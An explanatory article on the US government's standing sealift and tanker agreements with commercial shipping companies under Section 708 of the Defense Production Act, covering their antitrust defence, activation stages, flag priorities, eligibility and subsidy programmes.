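# The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement and other standing preparedness agreements under the Defense Production Act

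## What are the sealift agreements, and why do rival carriers need legal protection to plan together?

The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) and the Voluntary Tanker Agreement (VTA) are standing agreements between the United States government and competing shipping companies. The companies promise ships to the military for wars and other emergencies, and in peacetime they meet with defence planners and each other to plan how they would provide them. VISA covers dry cargo ships and the equipment that links ships to ports, road and rail, while the VTA covers tankers that carry refined fuel. Both rest on Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Members who act within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust lawsuits and prosecutions. The arrangement has drawn interest outside shipping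 because rival AI companies that want to coordinate on safety face a similar antitrust problem.

Congress passed the DPA less than three months after the Korean War began and modelled it on the war powers of the 1940s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The original law also allowed the President to fix wages and prices and ration consumer goods. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953 but left in place the power to form agreements with private industry.

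### Commercial ships and the US flag

The United States military relies on commercial ships to move its forces overseas and keep them supplied. The government has some sealift of its own, including the Ready Reserve Force, a fleet of cargo ships kept for military use, and it holds other ships on long-term charter. For the rest, the Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which moves US forces, buys space on scheduled shipping lines or charters whole vessels. When a war starts, a commercial ship may be in the wrong ocean or full of someone else's cargo, so the government wants firm promises in advance. According to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024), officials expect VISA members to cover "a significant portion of surge and sustainment requirements", meaning the first rush of troops and equipment and the resupply that follows.

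Both agreements centre on US-flag ships, which are ships registered under American law. A ship that an American company owns but registers in Panama is a foreign-flag ship. Federal law gives US-flag ships preference for military cargo. Under VISA, USTRANSCOM turns first to the US-flag ships of participants (the operators that have joined), then to the US-flag ships of other operators. Foreign-flag ships that belong to foreign companies outside the agreement come last.

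The Maritime Administration (MARAD), an agency of the Department of Transportation, sponsors both agreements, meaning that it proposes and runs them. USTRANSCOM decides how much capacity the military needs, signs contracts with each carrier, and calls on the ships once the Secretary of Defense approves. MARAD also checks whether using the promised ships for the military would leave civilian trade short, and warns USTRANSCOM if so.

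MARAD first published the text of VISA in February 1997, and the current version runs from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2029. It covers container ships, ships that vehicles drive onto, heavy-lift ships and ocean-going barges, along with containers, trailers, cranes and terminals. For VISA, dry cargo includes bottled water but not liquid carried loose in a ship's hold. The current tanker agreement dates from November 2022, when MARAD published its *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022). It covers product tankers, which are double-hulled ships that can carry at least two grades of refined fuel at once. MARAD's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)* explains that carriers receive no direct payment for enrolling a ship in VISA but get priority for military cargo in peacetime.

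### Why a planning meeting is a legal risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that it covers only unreasonable restraints. An older guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which restrains trade in some sense but may do so reasonably. The FTC enforces the antitrust laws alongside the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

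Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever reasons the companies offer. The FTC lists price fixing, bid rigging (competitors settling in advance who will win a contract) and market division (competitors sharing out customers or territories). Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which the FTC describes as an inquiry into the nature of the agreement, the harm it could do, and whether the companies reasonably need it to achieve some benefit to competition. Such a case can require a great deal of evidence. In either kind of case, private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their loss (treble damages), and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

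Suppose that three carriers run fifteen container ships between the US Gulf Coast and northern Europe, and a war plan calls for twelve ships within a month. If each carrier planned alone, they might all withdraw the same sailings and strand their customers. So they meet and tell each other which of their ships are half empty and which are due for repair. They agree that two carriers will hand over all their ships, that the third will keep three ships on the route and carry everyone's remaining customers, and that all will load at one terminal.

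A military planner would call this good logistics, but an exporter in Houston would see that three competitors had exchanged capacity data, agreed to cut sailings by four-fifths and left the route to one of them. Under antitrust law, that resembles an agreement to restrict output and divide the market. If freight rates then rose by $500 on each of 20,000 containers, exporters would lose $10 million and could claim $30 million in treble damages. The risk exists even without a war, because carriers that know each other's spare capacity can judge how far they can raise prices before losing business to a rival with room to take it.

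The carriers would answer that the government had asked for the plan and that the case should be judged under the rule of reason. They might well win, but no lawyer could promise that in advance. *Dealing with Competitors*, a chapter for lawyers who advise companies, warns that agreements among rivals whose "sole or principal effect" is to limit competition on price, terms, output or quality will probably violate Section 1, even when they concern a single customer. The point about single customers matters for sealift because the carriers that plan together also compete for the Defense Department's contracts.

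MARAD and USTRANSCOM co-hosted a classified meeting of this kind at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois on 14 January 2020, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Meeting*. VISA also allows carriers to charter space on each other's ships, share containers and terminals, and coordinate vessel movements during a military operation. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, bluntly described the appeal of voluntary agreements in general, saying they let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

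Carriers may need this protection less than the example implies, for two reasons. The first is that shipping already has an antitrust exemption. Ocean carriers can file agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates international shipping, and an agreement that has taken effect there enjoys "a limited antitrust exemption", according to the Commission's *World Shipping Council Agreement*. This is how competing lines lawfully share ships in ordinary trade. The exemption has limits, however. In June 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the World Shipping Council Agreement, which has 21 carriers as parties, violates shipping law. The filing system is also designed mainly for common carriers, the lines that offer regular service to the public. VISA also admits contract carriers, which sell transport to particular shippers, and tankers commonly work on charter.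 The exemption probably offers little to those operators.

Some people think companies exaggerate the antitrust risk of working together. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024 and are now working on a replacement. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strict enforcement, argued in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) that the rule of reason already lets too many harmful agreements through, and urged the agencies to stop speculating that enforcement deters useful collaboration. The institute may be right about joint ventures in general, but its argument seems weaker for sealift, where members have to discuss capacity, one of the legally riskiest subjects for rivals, and the government wants them to do so repeatedly.

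### How a Section 708 agreement takes effect

Section 708 is part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). Congress enacted most of its current procedure in 1975. An agreement among competitors under this section, known in the statute as a voluntary agreement, goes through five steps.

1. Someone must find that present conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" (Section 708(c)(1)). The statute gives this task to the President. President Trump made such a finding in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 to the Secretary of Defense, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. For the shipping agreements the Maritime Administrator makes it.

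2. The President may delegate the work to a sponsor, who must be an official that the Senate has confirmed (708(c)(2)). An executive order of 2012 passed the power to the Secretary of Transportation, among others, and the Secretary passed it to the Maritime Administrator.

3. The sponsor consults industry about the terms. It must first consult the Attorney General and the FTC, at least ten days ahead, and it needs the Attorney General's approval to approach the companies at all. Officials from the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC all take part in the meetings that develop the agreement, and the sponsor's official chairs them. The antitrust defence covers this drafting stage as well as the finished agreement.

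4. The sponsor approves the text and certifies in writing that it is "necessary to carry out the purposes of subsection (c)(1)", which means helping to provide for the national defence. It also sends a copy to Congress (708(f)(1)(A)).

5. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find in writing that this purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement "having less anticompetitive effects or without any voluntary agreement or plan of action" (708(f)(1)(B)). A plan of action is a documented method for carrying out an existing agreement. The Attorney General publishes the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

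The fifth step is a test of necessity. The Attorney General asks only whether an agreement less harmful to competition, or no agreement at all, would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Under the rule of reason, by contrast, a court looks at an agreement's overall effect on competition and can reject it because of the harm it does. An agreement that harmed competition a good deal could therefore pass the fifth step if the military had no other practical way to secure the ships.

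The Justice Department's published notices make it difficult to judge how closely it examines these agreements. For VISA, Jonathan Kanter, the head of its Antitrust Division, made the finding in a letter to the Maritime Administrator, Ann Phillips, on 26 September 2024. The public version, the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2024), repeats the statutory test and states that the Division reviewed the agreement and consulted the FTC. It names no alternative that the Division considered and rejected. It also describes VISA, the dry cargo agreement, as one in which participants agree "to make tankers available". The same phrase appears in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2022), which concerned the tanker agreement, so the drafter seems to have reused the earlier notice. This suggests that the published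 notice is a formality, though it does not show that the review itself was careless.

### What makes an agreement "standing"

VISA and the VTA stay in force between emergencies. In the tanker text, MARAD calls the VTA a "standby agreement" that becomes active when the military calls on the ships. This is possible because the first step requires only conditions that "may" pose a threat, and a threat to "preparedness programs" is enough. Competitors can therefore start to plan before there is a war or even a particular enemy.

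An agreement made during a crisis must go through nearly the same procedure. In 2009, Congress added a faster route for events that degrade or destroy critical infrastructure (708(c)(3)). If the President personally decides that a specific agreement is necessary, the sponsor may skip the ten-day consultation with the antitrust agencies, and it publishes the rules and meeting notices as soon as it can. The sponsor's certification and the Attorney General's finding are still required.

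The best argument for making these agreements in advance is the time they take. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the President delegated his Section 708 powers to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security on 27 March 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect that August. The current tanker agreement took three years. MARAD published a draft on 1 November 2019, received six sets of comments, held a public hearing by teleconference in August 2020, obtained the Justice Department's finding in September 2022 and published the final text that November. The published record does not show how much of that time the legal steps took, and there was no emergency to speed up the process. But even the five months needed for the pandemic agreement would be too long for an army that needs ships in the first weeks of a war.

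A standing agreement can weaken competition because rivals meet year after year to plan for a war that may never come. Any collusion could raise prices for their customers, who get nothing in return unless the military needs the ships. The Attorney General also has to judge what is necessary for an emergency that has not happened. To limit the risk, Congress made each agreement expire after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General both make their determinations again.

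## How do the agreements turn peacetime planning into ships for the military?

A carrier that joins VISA may wait years before the military calls on it. The agreement is on standby for that carrier from the day its acceptance takes effect until the military activates one of three stages, and it returns to standby once the military has deactivated all three. During standby, carriers plan with the government in a committee, and each holds a contract with USTRANSCOM for the capacity it has promised.

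### Planning on standby

The Joint Planning Advisory Group is a committee that the Maritime Administration (MARAD) and USTRANSCOM chair together and convene when they see fit. Each participant sends a representative, and so do the maritime unions. *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (2019), a MARAD brochure for carriers, describes the group as the "keystone" of the programme because it brings carriers into the Defense Department's own planning.

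Under the Maritime Administration's 2024 text, the group analyses what sealift the military would need in a contingency, identifies commercial capacity that could meet the need, and then develops and recommends "concepts of operations", or plans for how the carriers would carry out a particular movement. A contingency is a military operation that the Secretary of Defense designates as one or that becomes one by law. USTRANSCOM can ask for the same work on exercises and special movements. The chairs can also give a plan to a working group that includes only some of the carriers.

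If an army brigade had to travel from Texas to Poland, USTRANSCOM would supply the dates and the volume of equipment. The carriers would report which ships could reach the Gulf Coast in time and which of those could take military vehicles. On a ship that vehicles drive onto, the Maritime Administration counts a deck as militarily useful only if it has more than 7 feet 5 inches of clearance and can bear more than 150 pounds per square foot, according to its *Instructions for Enrollment in the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) Program* (2025). The group would then recommend which carriers should load what, and where.

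Carriers may not negotiate or discuss contracts with the Defense Department in the group. Those talks follow the department's ordinary contracting procedures, which keeps competitors from discussing prices together. The carriers still have to discuss their spare capacity in the group.

Some of the group's sessions are rehearsals. Over two days in June 2015, carriers, unions and port staff worked through the Defense Department's most demanding scenario in a classified tabletop exercise, a discussion of a simulated crisis in which no ships move. They compared the carriers' capacity with what the scenario required, checked the planners' assumptions and discussed whether there would be enough mariners. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Table Top Exercise* (2015) records that the carriers could meet the military's requirements.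 It also mentions "lessons learned" but does not name them, so an outsider cannot judge how far the carriers' capacity exceeded those requirements.

Kok (2021), in *Tabletop exercise refines Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement activation process*, reports that government and industry had seen a need for a clearer picture of what an activation would look like. After a 2018 exercise called Turbo Challenge, officials wrote a step-by-step guide, and in January 2021 they took more than 80 people through it in a five-hour online session. Participants recommended clarifying some provisions of the agreement, adding more points of contact with industry, and including port operations in future exercises. The agreement's text had evidently not been enough to show people what to do, even though VISA had been in place for more than twenty years.

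In a March 2024 notice, USTRANSCOM told carriers that they could hold a VISA contract without a facility clearance (official permission for a company to handle classified material) but would need one to join the planning group or classified exercises. A participant without a clearance could therefore have to supply ships under a plan it did not help make.

### The contract behind the promise

A carrier joins VISA by applying to MARAD and then signing a contingency contract with USTRANSCOM. The contract legally obliges the carrier to perform and sets how it will be paid. An attachment signed by the carrier, MARAD, USTRANSCOM and the Navy's Military Sealift Command records how much capacity the carrier has enrolled in each stage. Enrolment is voluntary, but MARAD tells operators that an enrolled ship must take part in an activation. The current contracts run from October 2024 to September 2029,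 with an option for five more years, according to USTRANSCOM's solicitation.

For Stages I and II, a carrier's pay follows the contract it signed in advance. Stage III pay used to have its own formulas. USTRANSCOM's (2015) contract documents included a "revenue based" method, with a worksheet for the carrier's space, revenue and expenses, and another based on its peacetime rates. For the 2024 contracts, USTRANSCOM removed two pricing methods, probably these, and kept only negotiated rates. A carrier could have used a formula to estimate its Stage III pay without further bargaining, but now it can be sure of that pay only if it negotiates a rate before the crisis.

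USTRANSCOM also moved the terms for scheduled services out of the VISA contract and into its Universal Services Contract, which it uses for everyday freight. The VISA contract now mainly covers chartering ships, along with related transport and equipment.

### From volunteers to Stage III

Activating VISA is a late step in a deployment. As Kok describes the usual sequence, the Defense Department first turns to the loaded ships it keeps near likely trouble spots, then to the government's reserve fleet. While that fleet gets under way, the department asks commercial carriers to volunteer US- and foreign-flag ships. If they offer too few, it turns to VISA.

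Requests for volunteers go to participants and other carriers at the same time. Participants that have signed Stage I or Stage II contracts get first priority if their ships can do the job. A volunteer can ask USTRANSCOM to apply the contract it has already negotiated, and the capacity it offers counts towards what it would have to provide if a stage were activated later. These terms give carriers some reason to volunteer early. According to a Maritime Administration pamphlet (2022), carriers had "always volunteered enough capacity" to make activation unnecessary.

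| Step | Condition | Share of capacity each participant must supply, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | The military asks for help | None |
| Stage I | Volunteers cannot meet the need | 15% |
| Stage II | Stage I and volunteers cannot meet the need | 40% |
| Stage III | Stages I and II cannot meet the need, and other shipping is unavailable | 50%, or all capacity on Maritime Security Program ships if that is more |

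The commander of USTRANSCOM activates each stage with the approval of the Secretary of Defense, then notifies the Maritime Administrator, who informs the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC. The percentages come from Kok and the 2022 pamphlet. The 2024 text fixes only the Stage III minimum, and the Defense Department sets the minimums for Stages I and II each year.

Each stage's share includes space the carrier has already supplied. A carrier with room for 10,000 standard containers, none of it on Maritime Security Program ships, would have to provide space for 1,500 in Stage I, another 2,500 in Stage II and another 1,000 in Stage III. If it had volunteered space for 1,000 at the start, it would have to provide only 500 more in Stage I. Ships on charter to the Defense Department do not count towards any stage, because the military already has the use of them.

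USTRANSCOM can also activate part of a stage. It may take some of the promised capacity from every participant, or call on only a few participants for some or all of theirs. For example, if the military were short only of ships for vehicles, it could choose not to call on the container lines.

A ship activated at any stage has to leave its commercial service. Tim Boemecke, who manages the commercial sealift programme at USTRANSCOM, told Kok that a ship in global trade would often have to unload its commercial cargo immediately and pick up military cargo. The ships would come under the operational control of Military Sealift Command. To reduce the disruption, participants may pool ships and terminals under government-approved Carrier Coordination Agreements. A participant can also seek permission to use foreign-flag ships for its normal peacetime military cargo while its US-flag ships are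 away. When the military no longer needs a ship, USTRANSCOM must allow a reasonable time for it to return to its regular schedule.

In Stage III, once the Secretary of Defense approves the activation, he asks the Secretary of Transportation to allocate ships under Title I of the DPA, which lets the government direct scarce goods and services to national defence. The Maritime Administration (MARAD) makes the allocation. According to Boemecke, it has this role because many Stage III ships work between US ports, and a civilian agency can try to limit the damage to the economy. The participants in January 2020 included TOTE Maritime Alaska, TOTE Maritime Puerto Rico and Pasha Hawaii Holdings, according to MARAD's notice of that month's planning meeting. If the military took ships from lines like these, shops in Alaska, Puerto Rico or Hawaii could run short.

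Federal law generally reserves trade between US ports for ships that meet special requirements. If an activation created a general shortage of these ships, participants that had lost theirs could apply for waivers to use other ships of about the same capacity.

After MARAD allocates the ships, USTRANSCOM signs contracts with their operators "using standard negotiating procedures". The 2024 text is unclear about pricing, because it also provides that Stage III pay will follow rates already negotiated in the contingency contract. If any price were still open, the carrier would be in a weak position, because its ship remains subject to requisition, meaning the government can take it for public use, until the carrier signs. A voluntary agreement can therefore end in something close to compulsion. If Stage III did not provide enough ships, the Department of Transportation would requisition more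 US-flagged or American-owned ships.

VISA would matter more for resupplying forces in a war than for the initial deployment. General Randall Reed, the commander of USTRANSCOM, told senators in March 2026 that an activated VISA would provide nearly 20% of the dry cargo capacity for moving forces to a war and over 95% of the ocean capacity for keeping them supplied with dry cargo (Reed (2026), in *Statement of General Randall Reed*). Government ships would carry much of the first wave, so a weak response from VISA carriers would probably do the most harm in the months after that.

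### Which flag comes first

Both agreements rank the commercial ships that the Defense Department can use. The ranking applies to peacetime cargo as well as contingencies.

| Type of capacity | Rank under VISA | Rank under the VTA |
|---|---|---|
| US-flag, participant | 1 | 1 |
| US-flag, other operator | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed US-flag and foreign-flag, participant | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed US-flag and foreign-flag, other operator | 4 | 4 |
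| Foreign-flag with a US owner or operator, participant | 5 | Not listed |
| Foreign-flag with a US owner or operator, other operator | 6 | 5 |
| Foreign-flag with a foreign owner or operator, outside the agreement | 7 | 6 |

Under VISA, a participant's capacity can include space it charters on another line's ship through a commercial sharing arrangement. Mixed capacity might combine a US-flag ship for the ocean crossing with a smaller foreign ship for the last leg. Under the VTA, operators can commit their own foreign-flag tankers if the planning committee accepts them, but the agreement gives those tankers no rank, which may be a drafting oversight.

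A ship's flag matters more than its operator's membership in VISA. A US-flag ship whose operator never joined ranks ahead of a participant's service that mixes US-flag and foreign-flag ships. Membership affects the ranking only between ships of the same kind.

The ranking decides who gets the cargo when several suitable ships are on offer. The Defense Department does not have to force every US-flag ship into service before it hires a foreign one. Foreign volunteers can help before Stage I, and the military cannot activate Stage III while adequate shipping is available elsewhere. Foreign ships therefore partly protect the domestic services that Stage III would disrupt.

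### How the tanker agreement differs

The VTA also has a planning committee, the Tanker Requirements Committee, which MARAD and USTRANSCOM chair. Its members include Military Sealift Command, the energy branch of the Defense Logistics Agency, the operators and the unions. It has the same three planning tasks as the VISA group and the same ban on contract talks.

Under the Maritime Administration's 2022 text, the committee also advises the agency on how much suitable tanker capacity each participant controls and identifies "National Defense Features", fittings that would make a commercial tanker more useful in a war. The chairs will generally not ask operators to share competitively sensitive information directly with one another, but they can make exceptions when necessary, under close supervision. The 2024 VISA text has no such rule for its planning group, even though carriers there discuss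 capacity too.

MARAD published the Voluntary Tanker Agreement in November 2022. More than a year later, on 20 December 2023, the military invited operators to sign the contingency contract that puts it into effect, according to USTRANSCOM's *Voluntary Tanker Agreement (VTA)* (2023).

#### One activation instead of three stages

The VTA has a single activation, triggered by a "tanker capacity emergency". The commander of USTRANSCOM must find that neither the commercial charter market nor other voluntary arrangements can supply the tankers that US forces need for operations outside the continental United States. The Secretary of Defense must then approve the activation. USTRANSCOM consults the committee about which enrolled tankers best suit the emergency, and may call on all or some of them.

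The test is whether tankers are available, regardless of price. If owners offered enough ships at three times the usual rate, the commander would probably struggle to declare an emergency. Activating the agreement would save little money, because the military pays the market rate under the VTA too.

#### What the military pays

That rate is the prevailing market rate when the ship is due to load. A USTRANSCOM contracting officer determines it under federal purchasing rules by comparing current market prices or earlier contracts. Most charters will be time charters, in which the military hires the ship by the day. The rate then stays the same throughout the charter, apart from adjustments for war risk insurance and, on a series of voyages, for fuel.

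If the market rate is $40,000 a day when a tanker loads for a 90-day charter and rises to $70,000 after 30 days, the owner would still receive $40,000 and would forgo $30,000 a day for the remaining 60 days, or $1.8 million. If the market fell instead, the military would pay more than the market rate. The military would also bear the full cost of a price spike before loading, whereas the VISA contracts allow both sides to settle Stage I and Stage II terms before a crisis.

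During the consultation on the agreement, one commenter wanted either Military Sealift Command or MARAD to determine the rate, instead of the military alone. The concern is reasonable, since the buyer decides what price is fair. MARAD replied that the change would blur the lines of authority and duplicate work, and that operators could raise concerns about the method with USTRANSCOM or in the committee. Raising them in the committee is hard to reconcile with the ban on contract discussions there, because debating how to calculate the market rate is close to debating the price.

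#### Sharing out a call for tankers

Under VISA, each carrier promises a percentage of its own capacity. Under the VTA, an operator's contribution depends on its share of the whole enrolled fleet. The rule applies to participants that receive no money from the Tanker Security Program. Operators that do receive payments must enrol every tanker in that programme. For the rest, the calculation is:

contribution = tonnage required × operator's tonnage ÷ total tonnage of all participants

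In this example, three operators are the only participants, and none is in the Tanker Security Program. They control 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 deadweight tons (a measure of the weight a ship can carry), or 200,000 in total. If the military calls for 50,000 tons, a quarter of the total, each operator owes a quarter of its own tonnage, or 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 tons.

These shares may not match whole ships, however. Suppose the military needs 50,000 tons, and the largest operator has two tankers of 50,000 tons each, the middle one has two of 30,000 and the smallest has one of 40,000. Their shares would be 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 tons. The tonnage calculation generally counts only tankers of more than 20,000 tons, so the two smaller shares are below the size of any ship that counts. The simplest answer is for the largest operator to send one tanker, which would supply the entire 50,000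 tons, twice its share, while its competitors supplied nothing. The agreement states that exact proportions may not be feasible, so the Maritime Administrator may allow such departures.

The operators can even out the burden because each agrees to make tankers or tanker capacity available to the others when MARAD asks, on the committee's advice. In this example, the middle operator could let the largest use 15,000 tons of its capacity, and the smallest could provide 10,000. The largest operator would then have given up 50,000 tons and got back 25,000, and each company would bear exactly its share.

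Whole ships are not the only complication:

- The tanker that best suits the military may belong to an operator that has already given more than its share.
- A ship that an operator has chartered from someone else for at least six months counts towards its tonnage, even if the charter forbids hiring the ship out again. If the smallest operator's only tanker were on such terms, it would owe 10,000 tons and have no ship to send.
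- Ships that the government requisitions count towards an operator's contribution, while ships already on charter to the Defense Department when the activation begins do not.

The formula makes an operator's burden harder to predict than under VISA. If a fourth operator joined with 50,000 tons, the largest operator's share of the same call would fall from 25,000 to 20,000 tons. If the military needed all 200,000 tons from the original three, they would have to supply it all, because the VTA has no equivalent of VISA's 50% level.

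Reed put the actual fleet at 18 tankers in March 2026, with ten in the Tanker Security Program and eight outside it. MARAD's 2022 pamphlet estimated that a long, major war would require more than 85 product tankers. In a war of that size, the military would probably want every enrolled ship, so there would be nothing to allocate. The formula would matter more in a smaller emergency that called for only two or three of the eight.

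## Who can join, what do they promise and what do they get?

Any company that runs suitable ships can apply to join either agreement, but most of the ships in both belong to operators that the government pays to keep them under the US flag.

### Who is eligible

An operator of US-flag ships can join VISA if it is organised under the law of a US state, a US territory or the District of Columbia. Under the Maritime Administration's 2024 text, each ship must be able to carry military cargo, including hazardous cargo, across an ocean. The operator proves this with documents such as Coast Guard inspection certificates. Tugs and barges also qualify if the operator can show it has enough tug power for every barge.

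Subsidiaries of foreign companies can join VISA. Maersk of Denmark, Hapag-Lloyd of Germany and CMA CGM of France (through its subsidiary APL) all have American companies in it. On the Maritime Administration's application form, applicants can prove nationality either by showing that US citizens hold a controlling interest or by passing the looser test for registering a ship under the US flag. For a corporation, that test mainly requires an American chief executive and chair, and a limit on the number of foreign directors. Subsidiaries of foreign companies must also explain how their ownership affects the government's access to their ships.

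MARAD used to admit new VISA members during an annual open season. The 2016 season ran from 29 July to 29 August and was the only planned chance that year to join and benefit from peacetime military contracts, according to Justia's *Maritime Administration July 29, 2016* (2016). MARAD changed the procedure in January 2018. The application form dated August 2025 still binds new members to the 2014 text of VISA, which the 2024 text replaced. This is probably an oversight, but a carrier that later had to prove its compliance would need to know which version it had signed.

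The VTA is mainly for operators of tankers or tug-and-barge combinations above 20,000 deadweight tons, but MARAD can admit operators of smaller vessels that meet a national security need. Three of the 14 tankers in the agreement in April 2026 were under 7,000 tons, according to the Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026). Chemical tankers and tankers that carry dirtier oils count only after officials certify that they can carry fuel to military quality standards.

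### What a carrier promises

A VISA carrier that wants the Defense Department's peacetime business must commit at least half of its US-flag capacity to Stage III, the last and largest call on its ships. If the carrier also belongs to the Maritime Security Program (MSP), which makes yearly payments for dry cargo ships in international trade, it must commit at least that half or all the ships the programme pays for, whichever is larger.

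Suppose a carrier has ten ships of equal capacity, six of them in the MSP. The minimum commitment is half its fleet, or five ships, but it must commit all six MSP ships. It doesn't have to commit any of the other four. If only four of its ships were in the MSP, it would have to commit those four plus capacity equal to one more.

The same carrier would have to promise five ships whether it had five in the MSP or none, so the payments for its first five MSP ships don't increase its commitment. They pay for the ships to stay under the US flag, which costs more than a foreign flag. MARAD argues that without the money, operators would probably move their ships to foreign registers, leaving little capacity to promise.

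Carriers have a commercial reason to promise more capacity for the earlier stages. A Defense Department contract of a year or longer normally includes a minimum commitment to Stage I, Stage II or both. A carrier that offers more than the minimum may receive a larger share of the cargo, and if it wins a contract on that basis, the higher commitment becomes binding. Carriers that work only between US ports must commit half of their capacity to Stage III but have no obligation in the earlier stages.

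Along with an activated ship, a carrier must supply the containers, other equipment and management needed to use the ship at its normal efficiency. Within seven days of joining, the carrier gives USTRANSCOM a list of the ships, facilities and equipment it has committed to each stage.

Operators in the Tanker Security Program (TSP), the MSP's counterpart for fuel, must likewise enrol every tanker the programme pays for. All VTA participants report their tonnage to MARAD twice a year so that officials can work out each participant's share of a call.

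### What a carrier gets in return

#### Priority for peacetime cargo

Participants' US-flag ships get first priority for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo. Military Sealift Command's *DRYVOY 2026* (2026), the Navy's form for hiring a dry cargo ship for a voyage, requires each bidder to state whether it belongs to VISA and whether the ship it offers is enrolled. A bidder can also state that it has applied to join and will enrol the ship, so a carrier can apply for membership when it wants to carry a particular cargo.

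This priority is worth less when there is less cargo to carry. In *Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel* (2026), the head of MARAD told a House subcommittee in June that the MSP depends on government payments, commercial cargo and cargo that the law reserves for US-flag ships. He said that the supply of reserved cargo was declining and that this was making the programme unstable. He blamed weak enforcement of the cargo rules and the Defense Department's failure to manage its cargo as a single system.

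The cargo shortage is worse for tankers. Carmel explained that a "buy American" law, the Berry Amendment, covers the military's dry goods but not its oil. The military therefore has to ship dry goods from the United States to its forces abroad, but it can buy fuel closer to where it needs it. Carmel said there was barely enough cargo for the ten tankers then in the TSP and called a plan to double the programme "risky". His doubts deserve some weight because he was asking Congress for the money to double it.

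#### Yearly payments

VISA pays nothing for enrolling a ship, so direct payments come through the two security programmes.

| | Maritime Security Program | Tanker Security Program |
|---|---|---|
| Matching agreement | VISA | VTA |
| Ships authorised | 60 | 20 |
| Ships in the programme, April 2026 | 60 | 9 |
| Payment per ship, fiscal year 2026 | $6.5 million | $8.16 million |
| Payment per ship, fiscal year 2027 | $6,675,500 | $8.38 million |
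| Funds enacted for 2026 | $390 million | $81.6 million |
| Funds requested for 2027 | $400.5 million | $167.6 million |

The budget figures come from the Maritime Administration's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027*. The payment rates are in the U.S. Code, and PolicyRisk's *§53106 Payments* gives the full MSP schedule, with payments rising to $7,832,000 a ship by 2039. Payment at these rates depends on Congress providing the money each year. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the rate for dry cargo ships works out at about $18,300 a day.

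The number of tankers in the TSP changes from month to month. The fleet report shows nine in early April, down from ten at the previous count, and Carmel put the number at ten in June.

To qualify for the money, a dry cargo ship must be no more than 15 years old when it joins the MSP, and it must leave by the age of 25. Operators replace ageing ships themselves, which brought in nine new ships in fiscal year 2024. An MSP ship must also work in foreign trade for at least 320 days a year, and the operator loses part of the payment for each day it falls short, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Carriers that serve only Hawaii, Alaska or Puerto Rico from the mainland therefore have little use for the programme.

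MARAD issued a rule for the TSP in June 2026, and it took effect on 23 July. The rule sets out which tankers qualify and limits how much they can work on government charters, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Set for U.S. Tanker Security Program Payments* (2026). The limits are probably there to stop the government from paying an operator to keep a tanker available while the government is already hiring that ship.

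#### Insurance and replacement ships

Marine insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners buy separate cover, which can become very expensive or unavailable when fighting starts. Under VISA, the Department of Transportation provides war risk insurance without charging a premium if carriers cannot buy it on reasonable terms. Under the VTA, the military pays any increase in war risk premiums for tankers it hires by the day, or MARAD provides the cover itself.

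Carriers also risk losing customers while their ships are away. The law reserves much government cargo for US-flag ships, so a carrier that hands its ships to the military could lose that business to a rival that keeps its own. Both agreements therefore provide for temporary foreign-flag replacements. Operators in the two security programmes have the clearest right to them. Their replacement ships can carry reserved cargo, including shipments for civilian agencies, but carrying military cargo requires a waiver or USTRANSCOM's approval.

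### What the industry asked for in the tanker agreement

Three shipping companies (Crowley, Maersk Line and Schuyler Line) and a trade association, American Waterways Operators, commented on the Maritime Administration's 2019 draft of the tanker agreement. The other two comments came from a member of the Navy League, a group that supports American sea power, and from Tim Boemecke of USTRANSCOM. The agency's 2022 notice does not match comments to names, so it does not show which requests came from carriers.

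Four of the six commenters wanted incentives to carry government cargo in peacetime, like those in VISA and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a similar arrangement with airlines. MARAD answered that VTA participants would receive contracting priority under existing Defense Department policy. One commenter wanted the agreement itself to promise participants the first opportunity to carry the military's fuel, and MARAD added that promise. This was a small concession, because it gives participants first claim on cargo without guaranteeing that there will be any.

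One commenter asked MARAD to limit the VTA to tankers that work only in international trade, to encourage owners to bring more ocean-going ships under the US flag. Another asked for extra priority for tankers qualified to trade between US ports, to strengthen the domestic fleet. MARAD refused both requests because it wanted as much US-flag tonnage as possible, wherever the ships normally sailed. It also noted that other agencies could give domestic tankers more priority.

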